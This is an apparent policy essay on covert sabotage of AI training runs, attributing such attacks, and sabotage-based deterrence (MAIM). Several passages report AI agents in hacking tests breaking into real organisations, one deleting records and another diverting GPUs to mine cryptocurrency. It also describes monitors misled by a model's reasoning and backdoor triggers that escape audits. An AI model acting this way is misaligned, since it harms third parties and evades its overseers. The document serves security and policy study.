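A developer can protect its data and code by computing a short fingerprint of each approved file and cryptographically signing the list of fingerprints. Changing even one character of a file changes its fingerprint. Before each job, and at intervals during it, every machine compares its files with the signed list. If the account of the ByteDance discovery is accurate, this check would have used very few resources and exposed the altered code at the first comparison, months before it was found.

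Records could also show where a model came from. Tian's former colleagues allege that he presented an openly available image model to them as one his project had trained. He has not responded to the allegation. A signed record linking each model to the run that produced it would let anyone on the team check.

A signature proves only that a file is the one somebody approved. It would not reveal an error that an authorised employee approved, or data that an attacker corrupted before the developer collected it. It could also miss software that alters programs only in memory, as fast16 did. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect programs and data while they are in use, is meant to prevent some of these changes in memory.

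Sabotage is hardest to detect by auditing the finished model, because a planted flaw might appear only in response to a rare phrase or situation, and the model could pass every ordinary test. If one prompt in a million triggered the flaw, testers who tried 100,000 random prompts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing suspicious prompts or examining the model's internal workings, but a clean result cannot rule out a flaw they did not think to look for. There is also no good estimate of how often they would miss a flaw planted by a state.

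For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such assessments, but the ranking suggests that these protections are still far from routine.

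### Does noise hide sabotage?

Sabotage might go unnoticed because training is already so unreliable. Engineers expect daily breakdowns, restart jobs by habit and have plausible explanations ready for a disappointing training loss. ByteDance's engineers wasted weeks looking for bugs when the cause was a defective chip, even though nobody had tried to hide the fault.

Developers can reply that they measure far more than Iran did at Natanz. A developer with reproducible training can also repeat a step exactly, on different machines, as often as it likes, whereas Iran could not rerun an hour of a centrifuge's operation to see whether it would break again. Google can find a faulty chip in minutes. Sabotage that acts through individual machines would therefore be much easier to detect at such a developer than the noise suggests.

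This reply is convincing for wrong calculations on particular machines, but weaker for the other routes. Repeating a step would not reveal tampering with shared code or data, and the loss forecast could miss sabotage that wastes several weeks. The published figures also come from companies that are proud of their monitoring. The measurements pass through the developer's own software, which an attacker could control. Natanz had many readings too, but Stuxnet controlled some of them. A developer therefore needs at least a few checks that run on separate systems under different people's control.

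A more basic problem is that most of these tools are built to resume training. When engineers trace corruption to a server, they remove the server and continue, much as Iran replaced its centrifuges. To learn whether somebody had tampered with it, they would have to preserve its software before wiping it and compare every file with a trusted copy. Testing the chip alone may not be enough, because Zheng and colleagues found that some defective GPUs gave a wrong result in as few as one in 100 million repetitions. A chip that passes its tests could still have caused the corruption through an ordinary defect.

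## Whether an AI developer could name the attacker

A developer that finds altered code in its training system still has to learn who altered it. The suspects are a rival state, a rival company, an insider, criminals and an AI system acting without instructions. AI systems became serious suspects in 2026, when several American developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Those incidents are also the best recent evidence of how long it takes to trace an attack involving an AI developer.

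### Five suspects

The entries in this table are rough judgements, based mostly on the cases described so far.

| Suspect | Likely aim | Evidence that would point to it | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Slowing the project without being caught | Intercepted messages, informants, tools from its earlier operations | Somebody else may have copied the tools |
| Rival company | Overtaking a competitor | Its internal messages and payments, if a court can order it to produce them | A state may have directed it |
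| Insider | A grudge, money or loyalty to somebody else | Login records, bank records, contacts | An intruder may have stolen the account |
| Criminals | Money | A ransom demand, servers from earlier thefts | A state may be posing as criminals or hiring them |
| AI system | Completing a task it was given | Records of its actions and instructions | Somebody may have told it to attack |

Criminals are the easiest suspects to rule out, because they make no money from covertly slowing a training run unless someone pays them to do it or they have bet against the developer's shares.

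An insider may be the easiest attacker to find. At ByteDance, login records apparently led the team to Tian Keyu within about a day. But a login record identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may have used. Finding out whether an insider was working for a foreign state is harder still, because it takes bank records, phone records and perhaps surveillance, which police and counter-intelligence officers can obtain but an employer mostly cannot. A developer that closes the case after catching a disgruntled engineer could therefore miss that a state had recruited them.

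An AI system can harm the project that is training it. In March 2026, Alibaba researchers reported that an experimental agent called ROME had, without being asked, diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency (Bloch, *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*). An engineer who saw only that training had slowed could have blamed faulty hardware or suspected sabotage.

An AI system's own explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed its Claude models' attacks on real companies to their belief that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later regretted basing such strong claims on what the models had written. By then it had run a test that is impossible with a human suspect. It restarted a model partway through the incident, changed the evidence in front of it, and checked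 whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

Accidents of this kind also make it harder to judge a rival's intent. If a model being tested at a Chinese laboratory broke into an American developer's systems, investigators would trace the attack to a Chinese company, and many officials would suspect the Chinese government.

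### How a developer differs from earlier victims

Few states would both want to stop a leading AI project and be able to reach it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney analyse the case where the United States leads and China has a reason to sabotage it. A short list of suspects helps investigators, but Baliga and colleagues argue that an obvious suspect also makes it easier for others to attack without being blamed.

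The victim would probably be a private company, without a government's intelligence sources. Sony Pictures, for example, could not have placed sensors in North Korean networks the way the US government reportedly did. A developer would probably need a government's help to connect a group of hackers with a state.

A developer may want to keep the attack secret to protect its reputation or its plans, but secrecy can also keep other attacks from being discovered. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and within three days it had found three more break-ins. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the victims of those break-ins might still not know about them.

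The developer may also have destroyed the evidence by wiping faulty servers to resume training, and any surviving records may be unreliable. After the Hugging Face incident, 7 per cent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined were falsified, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### The break-ins of 2026

In each incident, a model taking a hacking test reached real computers outside the test. According to OpenAI, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to 9 July, before they reached Hugging Face, and their last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off their access. Hugging Face therefore noticed within about two and a half days of the first compromise.

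Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company could not identify the model or its operator. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity inside its own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials in files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced this five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

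| Victim | Break-in began | Victim noticed | Source identified | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research systems | 26 June | 27 June | 27 June | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | April at the earliest | Two had not by 27 July | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Third parties, by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Unclear | August | Anthropic |
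| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear, but public in September | Unclear |

The case in the first row is the closest to a developer investigating damage to its own project. The day after agents took control of an internal OpenAI server, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but saw no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator access. The responders made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI had found the source in a day, but took another 23 days to learn that its agents had attacked another company.

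The dates for Google are less useful. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the May break-ins in September. But TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Google had kept them quiet for months, so the interval includes time when Google already knew about them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a break-in at one company on 5 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests on 4 August.

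The victims were worse at detecting and tracing the break-ins than the Hugging Face case alone suggests. Anthropic could at first reach only two of Claude's three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but only Anthropic's later review traced it to Claude. These victims had less reason to be watchful than a developer guarding its most important training run. Most of the break-ins also caused no obvious damage, although one Claude model deleted some of its victim's records.

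Even the quick identifications are a best case, because the company responsible searched its own records and admitted what it found, which a hostile state would not do. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself, since the name of an OpenAI server appeared in the evidence Hugging Face had. But that name would not have shown whether OpenAI had ordered the attack, an employee had acted alone, or an outsider was using OpenAI's computers.

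OpenAI's admission did not immediately settle the facts either. On 26 August, 36 days later, the AI evaluation organisation METR published an independent review. It found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Faster analysis, fewer human habits

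So far, AI has been more useful for reconstructing attacks quickly than for identifying attackers. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. But Hugging Face did not learn from this work who was responsible.

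The investigators also had trouble finding a usable AI model. Fortune (2026) reports that safety guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download. An AI developer could use its own models, but it should not rely on one whose training may have been sabotaged.

Anthropic's searches show that automated analysis can cover millions of transcripts but can still miss incidents. Its first, AI-run search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. But new monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the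 model's written reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. A human attacker could try to mislead an automated investigator in the same way.

Wildeford and Delaney predict that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that attribution could become "genuinely impossible" when AI systems carry out attacks themselves. The first prediction is plausible, since the GRU forged clues by hand in 2018 that pointed to North Korea, and AI could make such forgeries easier. But it is not a measured result, and a forger would still need to fool investigators who have intelligence from outside the code.

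Investigators have been able to tell what kind of attacker they face even when the code was machine-written. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google attributed an AI-built attack program to a criminal group. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that investigators traced a largely automated theft of thousands of credentials to a suspected "financially motivated actor". Such findings would help a developer tell criminals from states, but if a state was responsible, the developer would still need to find out which one.

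Some traditional clues become less useful when AI agents carry out the attack. Agents can work at any hour, so the timing of their actions reveals little about where their operators live. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were busiest on a Saturday, when they carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 actions. Identifying the model may not help much either if anyone can download it. But thousands of automated actions can leave a long trail if the victim keeps the records.

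### What to arrange before an attack

The simplest preparation is to keep records for a long time. Anthropic found the January incident in August, more than six months later, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would no longer have had them to search. Developers should also copy a suspicious server's contents before wiping it. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face through files it had preserved before cleaning up. Developers should store the copies where neither the training staff nor the AI systems can alter them.

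Outside investigators need access too, and it can take weeks to agree on terms. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Anthropic was already discussing a review with METR on 30 July, and announced a signed agreement in September. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which suggests that preparing for an outside review can expose what an internal search missed. A developer that expects state sabotage could negotiate similar terms with a forensic company in advance.

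The developer also needs an arrangement with its government. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI as the top priority, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. They ranked joint incident-response plans third for cost-effectiveness. The paper also recommends vetting staff and sharing classified intelligence with developers. Irregular, which employs several of the paper's authors, ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Google incidents, but sharing intelligence would help whoever did the testing.

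Legal disclosure duties could help victims who haven't noticed an attack. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for tests of advanced models. Such rules would not get a foreign state to admit an attack, but they could help victims rule out an accident at another domestic developer sooner.

An agreement with the government should settle whom the developer calls, who preserves the evidence and which employees may see classified intelligence. If no employee has clearance, the government might know who attacked the project and still be unable to tell the developer.

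## Whether threats of retaliation can work at these speeds

If a government learns which state sabotaged an AI project, it can punish that state, and the prospect of punishment may prevent some attacks. MAIM relies on a different threat, that rivals will sabotage any project that seems about to give one state dominance over the others. People often confuse the two because both are forms of deterrence, but detecting and attributing sabotage matters much more for the threat of punishment than for MAIM.

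### Punishing sabotage and threatening it

| | Threat to punish a saboteur | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the threat | A state that fears sabotage | A state that fears a rival's AI project |
| What it should prevent | Attacks on AI projects | Bids for AI dominance |
| What that state has to find out | That an attack happened, and who did it | How close the rival is to success |
| When it has to act | While punishment can still hurt the attacker | Before the rival succeeds |

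In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this difference to answer critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project they saw as an imminent threat rather than wait to be attacked. They say it does not depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if no one could prove who was responsible. This is correct within limits, since a state deciding whether to race for dominance only has to believe that some rival would stop it.

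The two threats also undermine each other. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's biggest credibility problem is that a threat of punishment could deter the sabotage itself. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to plan specific responses to the theft or sabotage of its AI. To the extent that such a policy worked, American developers would have less to fear from MAIM.

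### From spying to open hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions against a rival's project in an escalation ladder, from least to most serious. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on earlier attacks.

| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, breaking into staff phones | Often nothing |
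| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, degrading training runs, making GPUs fail more often | Faults or poor results with no clear cause |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | An attack, within hours |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | An attack, at once |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | An attack or an open threat, at once |

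Nuclear rivals once mapped the steps towards a launch to limit misunderstandings. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to do the same, so that nobody escalates after misreading a limited cyberattack.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Covert sabotage does not fit well with that aim, because a threat can only deter people who understand it and covert sabotage works by passing for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, and they count it as an advantage that some of these leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. A developer that mistook such an attack for a hardware fault would carry on, so the attack would delay the project without deterring anyone.

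They answer that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that every state knows about it and knows that the others do too. Individual attacks can stay secret, much as speed cameras can stay hidden and still slow drivers who know the police use them on that road. States could create this knowledge through talks and declared policies. If covert sabotage failed, they could still move on to overt attacks that nobody would mistake for an accident.

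This removes the contradiction in principle, but in practice a developer that suffers covert sabotage gets no confirmation that the threat is real, whereas a driver who ignores the cameras gets a fine in the post. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". But the target has to recognise the message, so the early escalations would have to be overt, or the saboteur would have to admit them privately. Either way, the victim would learn where to look for the intruder, and the saboteur would probably lose its access.

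A developer that knows its rivals are ready to degrade its training also has reason to suspect them whenever a run goes wrong, and large runs go wrong every day. It would investigate failures more thoroughly, which would make covert sabotage harder, but it would probably also blame rivals for more accidents.

### The arithmetic of punishment

A state that is considering sabotage can weigh what it would gain against the punishment it expects. The threat deters it if

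chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of response × cost of the punishment > gain from the attack.

The chance of attribution is conditional on the victim detecting the attack, and the chance of response is conditional on the victim identifying the attacker. All three steps have to happen before a deadline, after which punishment no longer matters to the attacker. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates of these chances. As Lin points out, attackers can never be sure of staying hidden, so the left side is above zero, but it may still be too small to deter them.

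The next table compares an overt attack that halts a training cluster with a covert one that degrades a training run. The percentages are invented, and the attacker gains the same amount from either attack.

| | Overt attack | Covert attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects it in time | 99% | 30% |
| Victim then identifies the state in time | 80% | 60% |
| Victim then retaliates in time | 50% | 40% |
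| Overall chance of punishment | 40% | 7% |
| Punishment needed to deter | 2.5 times the gain | 14 times the gain |

A punishment three times as large as the attacker's gain would therefore deter the overt attack but be far too small to deter the covert one. Perfect attribution would lower the punishment needed for the covert attack from 14 to about 8 times the gain. Raising the chance of detection from 30 to 90 per cent would lower it to less than 5 times. Because the chances multiply, the lowest one has the most room for improvement, and for covert sabotage that is probably the chance of detection.

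A developer can also reduce what the attacker gains. If the developer notices damage quickly and returns to a clean checkpoint, the attacker achieves little, so a much smaller punishment is enough to deter an attack. Quick recovery helps even if nobody learns who the attacker was.

### When it makes sense to stay quiet

Whether a victim responds depends on what it stands to gain or lose by accusing someone. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses this choice as a "blame game", in which one state decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to blame it. An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. It may be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. A victim that blames an invulnerable attacker looks weak or invites retaliation. Staying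 quiet also hurts the victim, especially if the public is demanding action.

A victim that does not know which kind of attacker it faces should make the accusation if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above

(C − n) / (g + C),

where g is the benefit of blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the cost of blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the cost of staying quiet. If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a public outcry raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. Public pressure can therefore make an accusation rational on much weaker grounds, without any new evidence.

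A vulnerable attacker makes a similar calculation. If the victim is too unsure to make an accusation on suspicion alone, the attacker should hold back only when

k > G/l,

where k is the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it, G is the gain from attacking and l is the loss from being blamed. This is the deterrence condition again, with the three chances combined into one. An invulnerable attacker always attacks in this model, however good the victim's attribution is. That overstates the danger somewhat, because the model treats attacking as free. Stuxnet took years to develop, and a state might not make that effort for a small gain.

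Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, but that peace could be more stable if both sides improved theirs. A state that is bad at identifying attackers is likely to be attacked, and it may decide it has little to lose by attacking first.

### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues study a defender with several possible attackers, and show that better information can sometimes weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran has trouble telling Israeli attacks from Saudi ones. It retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. A third of Saudi attacks go unnoticed, a third look Israeli and a third look Saudi. Then Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks:

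| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One-third | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Israeli | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | One-third |
| Chance that Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |
| Iran retaliates | After every attack it detects | Never |

Before the change, an attack that looked Saudi was certainly Saudi, and one that looked Israeli had a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, just above the 75 per cent Iran needs to retaliate. Afterwards, Iran detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Its confidence that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi falls below 75 per cent, so it stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, and some of its attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence about Israeli-looking attacks then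 also falls below 75 per cent, so it stops retaliating altogether.

In the model, better detection weakens deterrence only when the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute and make once-clear clues ambiguous. This could happen to an AI developer, because repeating a training step can expose a wrong result without giving any hint of who caused it. If the newly detected attacks are as easy to attribute as the others, better detection always strengthens deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps too. But detection in the model is useful only for deciding whom to punish. A real developer can also use it to repair the damage, so it should still look for sabotage.

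Stronger evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. An apparent attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less likely to retaliate for it, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent. A government that once caught an attacker with an intercepted message could make the same mistake if it came to expect one after every attack.

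Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend that defenders commit in advance to retaliating more firmly after clear evidence than they would otherwise choose to, and perhaps less firmly after ambiguous evidence. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they advise policymakers to defend the national interest aggressively "when the right information is available", while accepting that no country can deter every cyberattack.

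### How much AI changes in 233 days

None of these models includes the time that detection and attribution take, which could be a serious omission for AI. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The table converts some intervals from earlier cases at that rate.

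| Interval | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officials privately identify the Viasat attackers | At most 28 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| The CIA reportedly attributes NotPetya | 127 to 156 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| Investigators find Stuxnet, by the shortest estimate | About 140 | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| Britain and the United States blame Russia for NotPetya | 233 | 2.1 | 4.4 times |

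If a government took as long to respond as Britain took to publicly attribute NotPetya, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would have doubled about twice since the attack. AI that can complete tasks four times as long does not make a state four times as powerful, and METR's tasks are largely about software. A government can retaliate once it is privately convinced of who was responsible, so the four to five months the CIA took may be the better guide to an attack that is obvious from the start. For covert sabotage, the time needed to notice the attack must be added.

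Late punishment can still deter an attack without undoing the attacker's gain, as long as the harm it does to the attacker outweighs that gain. It fails if the attacker has by then become too strong to punish, which Edwards and colleagues describe as going from vulnerable to invulnerable. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this happening each month, a punishment expected eight months after the attack keeps about two-thirds of its deterrent value, but one expected after 32 months, roughly the delay in the Olympic case, keeps only a fifth. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the punishment after eight months keeps less than a fifth.

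The answer therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI could protect a state from its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead would bring this protection suddenly. They note that China stayed about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and think that countries could probably protect their nuclear weapons well enough to keep them as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one if AI systems did all its AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. If they are right, a state that expects to gain such a lead soon has little reason to fear retaliation the following year.

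But sabotage slows the victim without speeding up the attacker. A state far behind might only narrow the gap, and could then still be punished. Late retaliation is therefore least likely to deter a state already close to the lead.

### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

MAIM avoids the problem of late punishment because the saboteur acts first, but the sabotage has to do enough damage. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that halting an AI project is about as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it, since the state loses the project either way. Even a credible threat might therefore not persuade it to stop.

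If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the victim loses only its project, a state that races still has a 20 per cent chance of winning, compared with none if it halts. Racing is then worthwhile if the prize is worth more than five times the cost of the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the prize may be lasting dominance over every rival, which would be worth far more than that.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers could return to a checkpoint saved before the damage and shut down equipment before an attack spread to all of it. The essay adds that in two tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. Such games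 are weak evidence, because their designers and players decide how well sabotage works. But if sabotage only causes delay, the threat has to include attacks on other targets, which makes it a threat of punishment with a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Escalating sabotage would show a state how far its rivals were prepared to go, and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. Protecting a project against sabotage would also divert money and effort from research. This is plausible, but more modest than the original paper's claim that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

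### Recognising a bid for dominance in time

MAIM also requires the saboteur to detect its rival's progress, which is difficult. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Counting chips and data centres would not be enough to track progress, because a model can advance without large increases in either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American rivals.

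Arnold also worries about a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed limits would reduce the risk. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a state that prepares sabotage and announces its readiness gives its rival a new reason to strike first.

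The timing depends on which activity triggers sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as one trigger, and say that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. MIRI objects that waiting for a recursion to begin leaves almost no margin for error. It also finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but might not know when to carry out the threat without those inspections. MIRI would prefer earlier limits that are easier to check, such as limits on chip production or on how much computing power a country concentrates in data centres.

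Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if states can see one another's projects well and sabotage them easily. Security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments in. They rate the risk of war in that world as high. Most measures that would help a developer detect sabotage would also make its project harder for a rival to watch or disrupt, so better security could gradually remove the conditions MAIM needs.

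### Punishing the wrong state

A faster response leaves less time to check who was responsible. If b is the benefit of punishing the right state and m is the cost of punishing an innocent one, retaliation is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above

m / (b + m).

If a mistaken response would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, as might be true of mild sanctions, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a mistake would do 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 95 per cent, the lowest probability that British analysts call "almost certain". A missile strike on another country's data centre could easily require that level of confidence.

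A suspected attack may not be an attack at all. Baliga and colleagues recall that before the 2018 American midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had in fact hired the hackers to simulate such an attack. An AI developer could similarly mistake a defective chip, a disgruntled employee or an AI model that escaped from a rival's test for state sabotage.

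Wrong accusations would also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to hold back. In the covert example, the attacker faces a 7 per cent chance of punishment. If it would face a 3 per cent chance even without attacking, because the victim might blame it for an accident, attacking raises its chance of punishment by only about 4 percentage points. The punishment needed to deter it then rises from 14 to 24 times its gain from attacking. Edwards and colleagues show that a wrong accusation can also start a conflict, if one state blames another for an accident or a third party's attack and the accused then finds it worthwhile to attack.

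A government can limit the harm by starting with penalties it can reverse, such as freezing assets, and holding back harsher ones until the evidence improves. But Baliga and colleagues' model suggests that a defender with a milder weapon may be tempted to use it whenever it is unsure, which leaves attackers with less to fear. The model allows only one response to each attack, however, whereas a real government can impose sanctions in the first month and do more in the sixth.

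Governments could settle some of these questions before an attack. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States has not said how it would respond to attacks on private AI developers. They think the government can usually identify the state behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. They propose a detailed classified plan and a shorter, less specific public warning, which together would cover cases where the accused state denies responsibility. If officials agreed in advance on how much evidence each response required, they could act sooner after an attack without lowering the standard of proof.
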